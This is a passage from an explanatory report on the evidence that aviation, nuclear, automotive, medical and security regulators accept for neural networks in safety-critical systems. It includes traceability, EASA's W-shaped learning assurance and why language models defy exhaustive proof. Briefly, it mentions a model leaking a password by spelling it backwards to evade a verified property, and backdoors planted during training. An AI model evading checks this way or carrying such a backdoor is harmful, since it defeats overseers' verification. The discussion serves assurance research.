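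The storage savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB table, which gives a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But that table belongs to a larger system. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft per second. Storing the correct instruction for every point on these smaller grids, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the Safety Net needs in each case.

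A more compact format for the correction table could shrink VCAS to an estimated 20 MiB, and networks may be more useful on a bigger grid. Christensen and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of the method and say a production version would be considerably larger. The guarantee is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show that using a network was worthwhile for these two systems.

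The guarantee also applies only at grid points. HCAS stores bearings at intervals of 9 degrees and its two greatest distances are 8,000 ft apart, so rounding to the nearest grid point can change the situation considerably. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, but the Safety Nets use the nearest one. The exhaustive check doesn't show that this entry's instruction is right for situations between grid points.

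For an earlier Safety Net, Damour and colleagues divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and used solvers, including Reluplex, to check whether the network's instructions were acceptable throughout each box. If the solvers couldn't confirm this, the system used the original table for that box. The guarantee therefore covered continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time until the two aircraft are closest.

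In both versions, the evidence is only as good as the original table. If the engineers who calculated it made a wrong assumption about how pilots respond, the Safety Net would reproduce the resulting bad advice perfectly, just as ordinary code can correctly implement a bad requirement. Within its limits, a Safety Net serves the purpose of traceability well, since at the grid points it can't give an instruction that the specification doesn't call for. Christensen and colleagues argue from this that it meets several European objectives for machine learning in aircraft.

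### Why a language model is different

A language model has far too many possible inputs for an exhaustive check. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5000.

A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the universe began would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Limiting the tests to shorter inputs doesn't help much, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token inputs.

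A proof with two cases covers every input to the |x1 − x2| network, so the number of inputs alone doesn't rule out a proof. But "answer the user's question helpfully" and "Recognise a runway" don't define the right output for every input, and nobody could write a table of 10^5000 correct answers. Adelard finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which also limits what testing can achieve.

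Developers could specify a narrower property, such as that the model must never output a particular password. That is precise enough for a solver to try to prove, but the proof would have to cover every prompt, whereas the results for GPT-2 concern tiny changes to single inputs. A model could also satisfy the property and still reveal the password by spelling it backwards or describing it in words.

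Existing proofs about language cover much smaller networks. One set of properties in the 2026 competition concerns classifiers with about 4,000 weights, for tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. Researchers generate variations of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and use a solver to check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

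Developers can prove something about a small component that checks a language model's inputs, but the proof covers neither the language model nor the larger model that produces the numbers. A new way of phrasing the question could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

Statistical testing remains possible because it needs only a way to judge individual answers. If 30,000 independent and representative conversations contained no harmful answer, developers could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 do. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 100 such conversations daily. The claim would also depend on the judge recognising every harmful answer, and it would no longer hold if people started using the model for something new.

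## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

EASA, the European aviation regulator, is prepared to accept evidence about a network's data, training and tested behaviour in place of a trace to its weights. For now, it limits this to components at assurance level C or lower, whose failure would have a major effect at worst. EASA applies this guidance project by project because its first general rules for AI are still only a proposal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is still developing its own guidance.

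### Rules, proposals and guidance

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems are general, so EASA has to work out what they mean for aviation. Its first attempt is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a non-binding set of detailed specifications published on 10 November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

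Until then, developers have EASA's concept papers. The latest finished version is *Concept Paper* Issue 02, from March 2024. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that it doesn't guarantee approval. Parts of it can still become binding on a particular project through special conditions, requirements EASA writes for a product with features its existing rules don't cover. EASA was already using its concept papers this way in 2023, according to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*.

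Industry is also writing a standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE. The group opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 listed the standard as still under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and in August Christensen and colleagues called it "forthcoming", under its older number, AS6983. The finished standard won't be law, but EASA plans to use it to fill in methods that the concept paper leaves open.

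### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its substitute "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements, generalise (work well on inputs not in its training data) and be robust (cope with disturbed or unexpected inputs).

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to code, and up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean added a second V, so that the drawing became a W. The first half covers training the network and the second covers turning it into a product. For the runway-sign detector, the steps that Cima and colleagues describe would look like this:

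1. **Requirements management.** Developers state which signs the detector must find and in what conditions.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and prepare pictures, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they decide which architectures to try, how to measure performance and how to choose between the results. They also set up the computers and software.
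4. **Model training.** They train candidate networks and compare them on the validation set until they have chosen one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the chosen network on the test set, study its failures, and estimate how well it will do on new pictures. The results go to the people responsible for system safety.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run.
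7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They measure running time, memory use and accuracy again for the converted network.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the team used the data correctly throughout, and that the data match the requirements.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the component against the requirements from step 1.

Steps 1 and 9 are conventional systems engineering. The ordinary software around the network follows its own V-cycle in parallel, so DO-178C still applies to it.

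Developers will usually repeat parts of the W several times. If the detector misses signs in snow at step 5, they have to return to step 2 for more snowy pictures. Cima and colleagues also warn against reusing the test set without careful control, which was a weakness of the level D runway-sign study.

### Operating conditions and data

Step 1 contains the part of learning assurance that most resembles traceability. Developers use the conditions in which the whole system will operate to define the network's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. They trace the domain's parameters back to the system's. This is objective DA-03 in EASA's paper. For example, "all weather" at system level might become a range of visibility for the network. Some of the domain's parameters, such as image brightness or camera blur from vibration, have no counterpart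 at system level.

The network's ranges can be narrower than the system's. In the earlier trace table, the detector found only 70% of signs in snow. The team could exclude snow from the network's domain even if the aircraft operates in it, but the system would then need some way to detect snow and withhold the network's output. Occasionally, developers may use a wider range than the network will encounter in operation, if that improves its performance. One range can also depend on another. In fog, for example, the detector might work only when the camera is close to the sign.

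Objective DA-04 covers the data. Developers must write requirements for:

- how relevant the data are to the intended use, and whether they cover the domain completely and in realistic proportions;
- where the data came from, and what happened to them at every later stage;
- how people label them;
- their format, accuracy and resolution;
- how to prevent corruption in storage and transmission;
- how independent the training, validation and test sets are from each other.

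EASA might tolerate some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets for a low-criticality component, but it expects strict independence at higher assurance levels. Developers who use outside data, such as a public collection of photographs, may start tracing it from a point after its true origin if they explain how the source was managed until then.

Under DA-07, specialists then review whether the domain's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. Every later check relies on this description of the domain. If it omits wet runways, for example, the team can collect complete data for the stated domain without collecting any pictures of wet runways.

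### The trained network and the finished product

The objectives for the network itself mostly concern its behaviour. Christensen and colleagues list quantified generalisation bounds, tests against the requirements, and evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its domain. A stable network's output doesn't change sharply when its input changes slightly. The evidence has to include edge cases, which are unusual in one respect (such as a very low sun), and corner cases, which are unusual in several respects at once (such as a low sun over a wet runway).

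Developers cannot yet meet some of these objectives, such as providing useful generalisation bounds for large networks, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may fall short.

Developers have to show that the trained network keeps its measured properties when it is converted for implementation, including after any quantization of its weights. This evidence is closer to ordinary software assurance, since engineers can compare the two versions on the same inputs.

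Explainability is the only part that involves looking inside the network. EASA distinguishes between what a pilot needs to know during a flight and what engineers, authorities and accident investigators need to know at other times. Those in the second group may want details of how the network works so they can find its limits, biases in the data, or parts of the domain where it performs badly. But an explanation can meet EASA's definition, "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", without saying what each weight is for.

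Assurance continues after the system enters service. EASA expects the system to monitor whether inputs are still within the network's domain and whether performance has declined, and to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations.

### What replaces the two code-level analyses

EASA's paper doesn't match its objectives to DO-178C's one by one, but the correspondence is roughly as follows.

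| Purpose in DO-178C | EASA's closest substitute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show that each requirement has an implementation | Tests of the trained network against its requirements | Failures on inputs outside the tests |
| Show why each part exists | Traces from operating conditions to the network's domain and data | What the network learned from the data |
| Report requirements that have no parent | Objectives DA-08 and DA-09, on derived requirements | Functions that nobody wrote down |
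| Find functions that no requirement calls for | Checks for bias in the data, tests of stability and robustness, explainability | Functions that nobody thought to look for |
| Stop unneeded functions from running | Monitoring of inputs and performance in operation | Unwanted behaviour on inputs that look normal |

The third row partly fills a gap in European guidance that Dmitriev and colleagues reported in their 2023 level C study, before Issue 02 came out. DA-08 and DA-09 now require developers to validate derived requirements and send them to the safety assessors. Derived requirements, such as a minimum image resolution, come from decisions about data, training and implementation. A function that the network learned by accident isn't a written requirement, so these objectives don't cover it.

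The search for unintended functions is even weaker. EASA requires developers to identify and remove unwanted bias in their data. A reviewer could cite this requirement to reject the earlier collection in which every foggy picture showed a red sign, but only if they thought to compare colour with weather.

EASA allows for these gaps. Where developers can't open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all its objectives, the paper calls for other ways of dealing with the remaining risk. This differs significantly from DO-178C's treatment of extraneous code.

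### Which networks, and at which levels?

EASA gives every AI system an assurance level and an AI level, which describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who carries out all actions. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions itself, but a person has full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, a person supervises remotely or is not involved.

| EASA document | Status | Techniques covered | AI levels |
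|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | Supervised learning, with initial objectives for unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | 1 to 3 |

Supervised learning uses training examples labelled with the right answers, while unsupervised learning uses unlabelled examples. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, rewarding good results. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

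EASA restricts use much more tightly by assurance level. Under Issue 02, it will at first accept supervised learning only if the AI component contains nothing at level A or B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance, and because methods for some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet at the highest levels.

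EASA also seems to rule out the way Dmitriev and colleagues built a level C system from two level D networks and a monitor. Issue 02 states that developers should not reduce the level of any item within an AI component. If EASA applied this limit to the runway-sign system, each network would apparently need level C evidence, and the study's solution to the missing traces would no longer work. EASA says it will revisit the limit when it has more experience.

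### Could a large language model qualify?

EASA has not yet published finished guidance for large language models. Issue 02 includes them in the agency's long-term plans but defers them to later versions. The proposed rules also defer generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

Proposed Issue 03 may go further. EASA announced that it completes the technical scope of the roadmap, which had included language models, but named only reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions. In September 2026, EASA still listed language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its annual AI conference. Even if the draft covers language models, it is still guidance under consultation.

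Issue 02's data objectives would be difficult to meet in any case. An engineer can write down ranges for visibility and camera height, but the possible requests to a chatbot have no obvious parameters. EASA accepts that engineers will have to define some parameters by meaning instead of by number, particularly for images, but its examples are properties such as weather and season. A developer would also have to show that trillions of tokens of general text are relevant and complete for the intended use.

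Language models could enter aviation more easily as tools on the ground. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that if someone fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of establishing that a tool is fit to rely on. An engineer could use a language model to draft a function for the landing-gear warning, then trace and test it under DO-178C. The evidence would concern the finished code, so nobody would need to explain the model's weights. If people relied on the output without checking it, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

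### The FAA and NASA

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses, gain experience, and build on existing aviation requirements and industry standards. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it doesn't give developers objectives comparable to EASA's. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both agencies as still developing guidance, aiming to adapt existing certification principles to AI rather than replace them.

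NASA doesn't certify aircraft, but its researchers drew up a list of evidence to help the FAA and industry. Agogino and colleagues consider the following necessary at a minimum:

- **Requirements:** what the function is for, its safety constraints, and where and how people will use it.
- **Design:** the choice of algorithm, and the model's design, complexity and performance.
- **Results:** whether the model reaches the required performance during development, at the end of development, and after conversion into a form that can run on the aircraft.
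- **Implementation:** how developers carry out that conversion.
- **Integration:** how the model fits into its component and then into the larger system.
- **Verification and validation:** checks on all of the above, including how well the data cover the requirements, formal proofs, and traceability "where applicable".

Aviation authorities define evidence as a record together with a statement that someone can verify. A developer who submits a folder of test pictures would also have to state, for example, that the network found 193 of the 200 signs in them, so that an evaluator could run the test and check.

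The list focuses on networks in which data flow only from input to output and whose weights are fixed after training on labelled examples. It leaves out unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and many language models undergo reinforcement learning late in training. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each assurance level requires, which Agogino and colleagues intend to address in a later version. A developer could therefore collect all the listed evidence and still not know whether it justified level D or level C.

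### Has an authority approved a network?

It is unclear whether any authority has approved a neural network for a certified aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency was working on several certification projects and might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026. The safety assessment would continue after the system entered service.

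That was a forecast, and CAPA does not name the system's developer or state its assurance level. When EASA summarised its AI work in September 2026, it listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. It said industry was already exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

The joint study by EASA and Daedalean suggests what evidence for a traffic detector might look like. Cima and colleagues used Daedalean's own system, in which a neural network detects other aircraft in camera images and a tracking stage follows them from one image to the next. The study examined how to recognise inputs unlike the training data, how to measure the network's uncertainty, and what hazards its errors could cause in the complete system. An approval based on this kind of evidence would cover the network together with the parts that check and filter its output. The study was not an approval, and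 it includes a disclaimer against taking it as a sign of future certification.

### Can a good process produce a bad network?

Developers could complete every step of the W and still produce a network that behaves wrongly. Software that meets DO-178C can also behave wrongly, and Holloway and Graydon found that the standard doesn't explain why its objectives are enough. But engineers can read ordinary code when they doubt it, whereas they can't tell from a network's training records what it learned.

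Christensen and colleagues argue that developers can't meet EASA's objectives with statistical tests alone, because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs. They also cite a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that proofs, runtime monitors and restrictions on a system's design each satisfy only some of the objectives, and that no single method was sufficient at every assurance level.

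EASA's papers address this problem without responding directly to these researchers. EASA concedes that breaking down a learned system's requirements may not fully describe its behaviour, but maintains that AI must not lower the level of safety. It therefore asks for evidence of the network's performance as well as records of its development, and for controls on the remaining risk. EASA also refuses to accept level A and B components, acknowledging that this evidence isn't yet strong enough for the most dangerous failures.

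A rough calculation supports drawing the line there, although EASA doesn't give it as a reason. For large aircraft, the usual limit on a system failure with major effects is about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this by testing alone takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months of continuous flying for a hundred aircraft. For a hazardous failure, which calls for level B, the limit is about one in 10 million hours, so the same hundred aircraft would have to fly for 34 years.

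## What evidence do other safety and security frameworks accept?

The main frameworks outside aviation also offer no way to trace a network's weights to requirements. Nuclear regulators look for protection in the system around the network. Standards for cars and medical devices rely on evidence about data and measured performance, much as EASA does. Security frameworks mostly treat weights as assets to protect and don't require anyone to explain them.

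### The two legs of a nuclear justification

In the UK, a nuclear operator has to justify a computer-based safety system in two ways, which the industry calls legs. The first is production excellence, in which the operator shows that every stage of development was done well, from the initial specification to the commissioned system. The second is independent confidence building, in which people outside the development team thoroughly assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. For ordinary software, these assessors can analyse the code and run their own tests.

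In its March 2026 report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard expects operators to use the same two legs for AI, but finds both weaker when a component has learned its behaviour.

Production excellence depends on agreement about what good practice is. But AI developers work largely by experiment, and their methods vary with the algorithm, data and resources. Any standard may soon be out of date. In its companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing a system.

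Better standards would solve only part of the problem. In ordinary development, each phase lets engineers catch mistakes from the previous one, but nobody can check a file of weights against the training data in this way. A team could follow every step of a better standard and still produce a faulty network, as it could with EASA's W-shaped process.

Independent assessors can analyse the inference software, for example to prove that a run-time error will never crash it. For the trained model, Adelard finds that they are often limited to black-box testing (supplying inputs and checking outputs).

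Black-box testing works better for ordinary software than for neural networks because testers can concentrate on boundaries. For the landing-gear warning, they might test 499 ft and 500 ft and reasonably assume that the program behaves the same way at 300 ft as at 499 ft. This relies on testers knowing where the boundaries are and on the program behaving predictably between them. Adelard warns that neither may be true of a network, and that defects have appeared far from any expected boundary.

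Adelard identifies several other limits on the evidence:

- A person usually has to define the right answer for each test or judge the output, which limits the number of tests.
- Developers often split one collection of data into training and test sets. If the whole collection has a flaw, the test set has it too.
- Some networks report how confident they are in an answer. There is little evidence that these figures match the probability of being right, so Adelard advises against relying on them in operation.
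- Even changing the order of the training data can alter the trained model significantly, so developers probably have to repeat the full validation after any change to the training inputs.

The UK approach uses two legs so that one can make up for weaknesses in the other. With a neural network, neither the developers nor the assessors can see how the design produces the behaviour, so both legs share a weakness that adding more assessors won't fix.

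Adelard concludes that developers currently can't show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. AI could still be used, because UK operators must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", and a fallible network may help them do so. For example, a robot that sometimes drops things could be justified if it keeps workers away from radiation and the remaining risk is tolerable. The operator would then focus on showing that the wider system can tolerate the network's errors, or detect and recover from them.

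Some evidence about the network is still necessary. Adelard proposes three principles for the data: relevance to the intended use, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. It compares this to an existing problem in nuclear safety, where operators who use a product's past service record to argue that it is safe must show that the record applies to the new use.

Adelard also grades the risk of using an AI component by the harm its failure could cause and by whether anyone would notice the failure.

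| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

DO-178C's levels depend on severity alone. Considering detectability as well makes sense for neural networks because their wrong answers can look plausible. Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of the table because it may be hard to determine.

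### Can anyone calculate how often an AI component fails?

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) also state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They therefore find it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function with any level of integrity, and suggest that the system's architecture may have to provide that integrity.

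Taken literally, the statement is too strong. If developers freeze a network and test it on a random, representative sample of its future inputs, the 3/*p* rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate. But these conditions are very hard to meet for the functions that matter most in a nuclear plant. A system that responds to reactor accidents would have to be tested on about 30,000 representative accidents to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands. Far fewer real accidents have occurred, and the value of simulated ones depends on the simulator's accuracy. The regulators' pessimism therefore seems justified for high-consequence functions.

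The regulators sort uses of AI by how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, they call for a robust check before anyone acts on it. If there is no time to check, the AI has to work properly or something more dependable has to contain its failures.

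A use of AI that looks harmless can still affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which also shuts down the reactor and makes extra demands on its safety systems.

For assurance, CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend starting from existing nuclear standards, identifying which parts don't work for AI, and controlling the remaining risk in other ways. They also favour the simplest technology that can do the job, and suggest dividing an AI system into modules with well-defined functions so that engineers can trace a fault to a module. This coarse form of traceability could link a requirement to one small network among several, but it is of little use when a single language model does everything.

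The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and there is no sign that the three regulators have replaced it. The US regulator, the NRC, still presents it on its website as a product of the three regulators' cooperation. The NRC says a review published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification might help. The agency is also rewriting its AI strategy, but the plans officials described in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* mainly concern its own use of AI.

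### What the UK regulator has learned since

ONR has gone further by working through specific applications with industry. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two of them, reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste by its properties. Both use supervised learning to interpret images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with UK regulation.

It predicts that, in the near term, each application will need its own framework of evidence, proportionate to the network's role and the risk it adds. It describes a single-task network as easier to validate than a multi-purpose generative model, because a person can more easily check a claim such as "this weld has a crack".

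This is encouraging for small networks, but in some of the cases that ONR considered, the network didn't play a significant role in the overall operation, and other steps partly compensated for its mistakes. The report is also not a formal regulatory position.

ONR assesses safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for the regulator, found the principles strong but concluded that the guidance on applying them would need interpretation for AI. ONR is now revising the principles. Its consultation was due to close on 18 September 2026, and it expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

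### A pattern for the argument

If every application needs its own evidence, developers need a way to organise it. One method ONR considered was Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, each of which contributes part of an assurance case, a structured argument that supports claims with evidence.

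In the proposed use of the weld reader, for example, the network sorts X-ray films into clear films and films with an unacceptable defect. A qualified radiographer reviews every film with a defect that needs action, but only periodically checks the cleared ones. The figures below are hypothetical.

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The network's share of the safety task is clear | Hazard analysis; description of the radiographer's role |
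| 2. Safety requirements | "Miss fewer than 1% of defective films" is strict enough | Review by welding and safety specialists |
| 3. Data | The films are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Records of sources, labels and types of defect |
| 4. Learning | The team had good reasons for its choice of model | Development log; results on internal test films |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirement on films its developers haven't seen | Independent test results |
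| 6. Deployment | The model still meets it in the complete system | Trials with the real scanner and radiographers |

With AMLAS, a developer links the 1% requirement to requirements for the data and then to measured results, rather than to lines of code as in ordinary software. For the nuclear industry, Adelard proposes similar work that would turn general principles for AI into claims and sub-claims and then identify the evidence for each.

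Writing out the claims also shows where evidence is missing. By the 3/*p* rule, the team needs to test the network on about 300 defective films, with no misses, to support the claim in stage 5. If one film in 200 shows a defect, the team would have to collect about 60,000 films to find that many. ONR notes that defective films are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, and that developers may have to consider using synthetic data or data from other applications. Using either makes it harder to show that the films are relevant, which is part of the claim in stage 3.

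The team could also set the network to flag more films as suspicious. It would then miss fewer defects but send more sound welds to the radiographer, which would reduce the benefit of using it.

An unintended function can go unnoticed even when the argument is complete. Adelard gives the example of a medical network that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-ray images because most of the positive cases came from there. Similarly, a weld reader could learn to recognise a workshop's stamp, and the runway-sign detector could learn to report "red" in fog.

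### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the automotive standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls for carmakers to trace safety requirements and provide evidence that software units contain no undesired functions. It highly recommends MC/DC at its strictest level. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system working as built fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

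ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It asks developers to:

1. derive safety requirements for the AI system from the hazards at the level of the whole vehicle;
2. choose an AI technology and an architecture that can meet them;
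3. specify, build, check and maintain the datasets under a lifecycle of their own;
4. test the trained system and analyse what could cause it to make errors;
5. monitor it on the road;
6. combine the results in an assurance argument.

Developers also have to justify their confidence in the training frameworks and other tools they use. This matters because an error in a training program can affect the weights without leaving evidence that a reviewer could read.

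ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning but deliberately omits the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It doesn't require a trace to individual weights. A carmaker therefore has considerable freedom to decide what evidence is enough, and an assessor has to judge the argument as well as check that the documents exist.

### Sorting AI by technology and use

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including those in factories and chemical plants. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is less restrictive. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether suitable methods of assurance exist.

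| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can apply existing functional safety standards | The six-weight distance network |
| II | Existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently | A runway-sign detector with a narrow task |
| III | No known set of methods is enough | A large language model that controls a safety function |

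The examples are not from TR 5469, and an assessor might classify them differently. A network's class depends on the available methods as well as on the network, so a better solver could move an unchanged network from class III to class II.

TR 5469 also classifies how people use the technology:

- **A1:** the AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** it is part of the safety system but can't make such decisions. It may only run diagnostics, for example.
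- **B1 and B2:** engineers use it only while developing the safety system. The two levels differ in whether automated decisions are possible.
- **C:** it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, like the AI that recommends less turbine maintenance.
- **D:** it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

For class II, developers choose the properties that the AI needs, such as robustness, and select methods to achieve and check them. They do this for collecting the data, learning from the data, and producing outputs in operation. At level D, the evidence mainly has to show that the separation works. This could make a class III model acceptable in a plant, but only because the model has no safety role.

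TR 5469 contains no requirements, so developers can't claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to provide requirements, along with guidance and worked examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025. Even when finished, it will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard and has no legal force of its own.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still expects conventional evidence for a device's software, including requirements, design documents, tests and the links between them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asks for descriptions of the trained model and the data, a risk assessment, and plans for monitoring performance in use. The central evidence is the device's performance on independent data that represent its intended patients, including separate results for relevant groups.

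The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval for some future changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer states what it will change, how it will test each new version and what harm the change could do. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within the plan without applying again each time. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, so regulators can accept a trained model without a trace to its weights. These decisions are weaker support for using AI in an automatic safety system, because many of the devices assist a clinician who also has other information about the patient, and because good average results in a clinical study can hide failures on rare inputs.

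### Security frameworks

Code-level assurance requires minimal functionality and a link between specification and implementation. The main security frameworks don't formally exempt neural network weights from either requirement, but they were written for ordinary systems, and most of the newer documents on AI deal with a different question.

The Common Criteria have no special rule for weights. From the fourth of their seven standard assurance levels, developers must give evaluators the "implementation representation", usually source code, from which the product can be made without further design decisions. If a network performs a security function, such as recognising faces at a locked door, its weights would seem to qualify too. An evaluator could receive the file but couldn't map it to the design in any useful way. The top two levels also require a complete mapping and minimal complexity,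 which looks impossible for a large network.

Developers could avoid the difficulty by keeping the network outside the security functions. A conventional program could control the lock, for example, and require a card as well as a matching face. They would then have to show that the network cannot interfere with the program.

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, has a control called "least functionality", which requires organisations to provide only essential capabilities and to restrict unneeded functions, ports, protocols, software and services. An organisation could meet it for a chatbot by closing network ports and removing tools that the chatbot doesn't need. The model could still write poetry or malware. The control doesn't specify whether an ability stored in the weights counts as a function.

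The catalogue also contains optional controls that require developers to show that a specification corresponds to the hardware and software. None of NIST's standard baselines includes these controls, so most organisations never have to decide how to apply them to weights.

NIST has started to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to a particular use. Its concept paper of August 2025 proposed five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays focus on protecting AI systems and their components. In SP 800-218A (2024), NIST likewise asks AI developers to protect weights from unauthorised access and modification.

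A cryptographic fingerprint is useful evidence because it can prove that the weights in operation are the ones the developer approved. But, like copying the trained values into the requirements, it does not detect mistakes already in those weights.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closer to adapting the demand for minimal functionality. Under it, developers should manage the security risks of models with functions the system doesn't need, such as accepting several kinds of input when only one is used. A developer could respond by blocking image uploads or choosing a smaller model. This seems a realistic version of the demand, but it covers only functions that someone has identified.

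The most demanding proposals for AI developers focus on preventing theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of protection against them. The highest level is meant to protect against attacks by the most capable states and includes isolated networks and specially developed hardware. None of these measures requires the developer to know what any weight does.

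This gap affects security as well as safety. Adelard warns that a model from an outside supplier may contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave in specific circumstances, and that buyers often can't establish where its training data came from. Strict access controls guard against later changes to the model file, but they wouldn't remove a backdoor that an attacker had planted during training.

### The frameworks compared

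In the table, "accepted evidence" means what each document asks for or proposes where a trace to the weights would otherwise be expected.

| Sector | Document | Legal status | Accepted evidence | Model types covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, UK | Research report by Adelard | Advice to the regulator | Development records, independent tests, and a wider system that tolerates errors | Mainly models trained before use |
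| Nuclear, UK | Sandbox report by ONR | Not a formal regulatory position | A framework for each application | Supervised models with one task |
| Nuclear, Canada, UK and US | Joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC | Neither a requirement nor guidance | Existing standards, analysis of gaps, and protective architecture | AI in general |
| Any | AMLAS | Voluntary method | Claims about requirements, data, learning, tests and deployment | Mainly supervised learning |
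| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Assurance argument based on data, tests, analysis and monitoring | Mainly machine learning, with no detail on particular methods |
| General functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report | Methods chosen by class of technology and level of use | AI in general, but no adequate methods for class III |
| General functional safety | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in 2025 | Requirements developed from TR 5469 | AI in safety-related systems |
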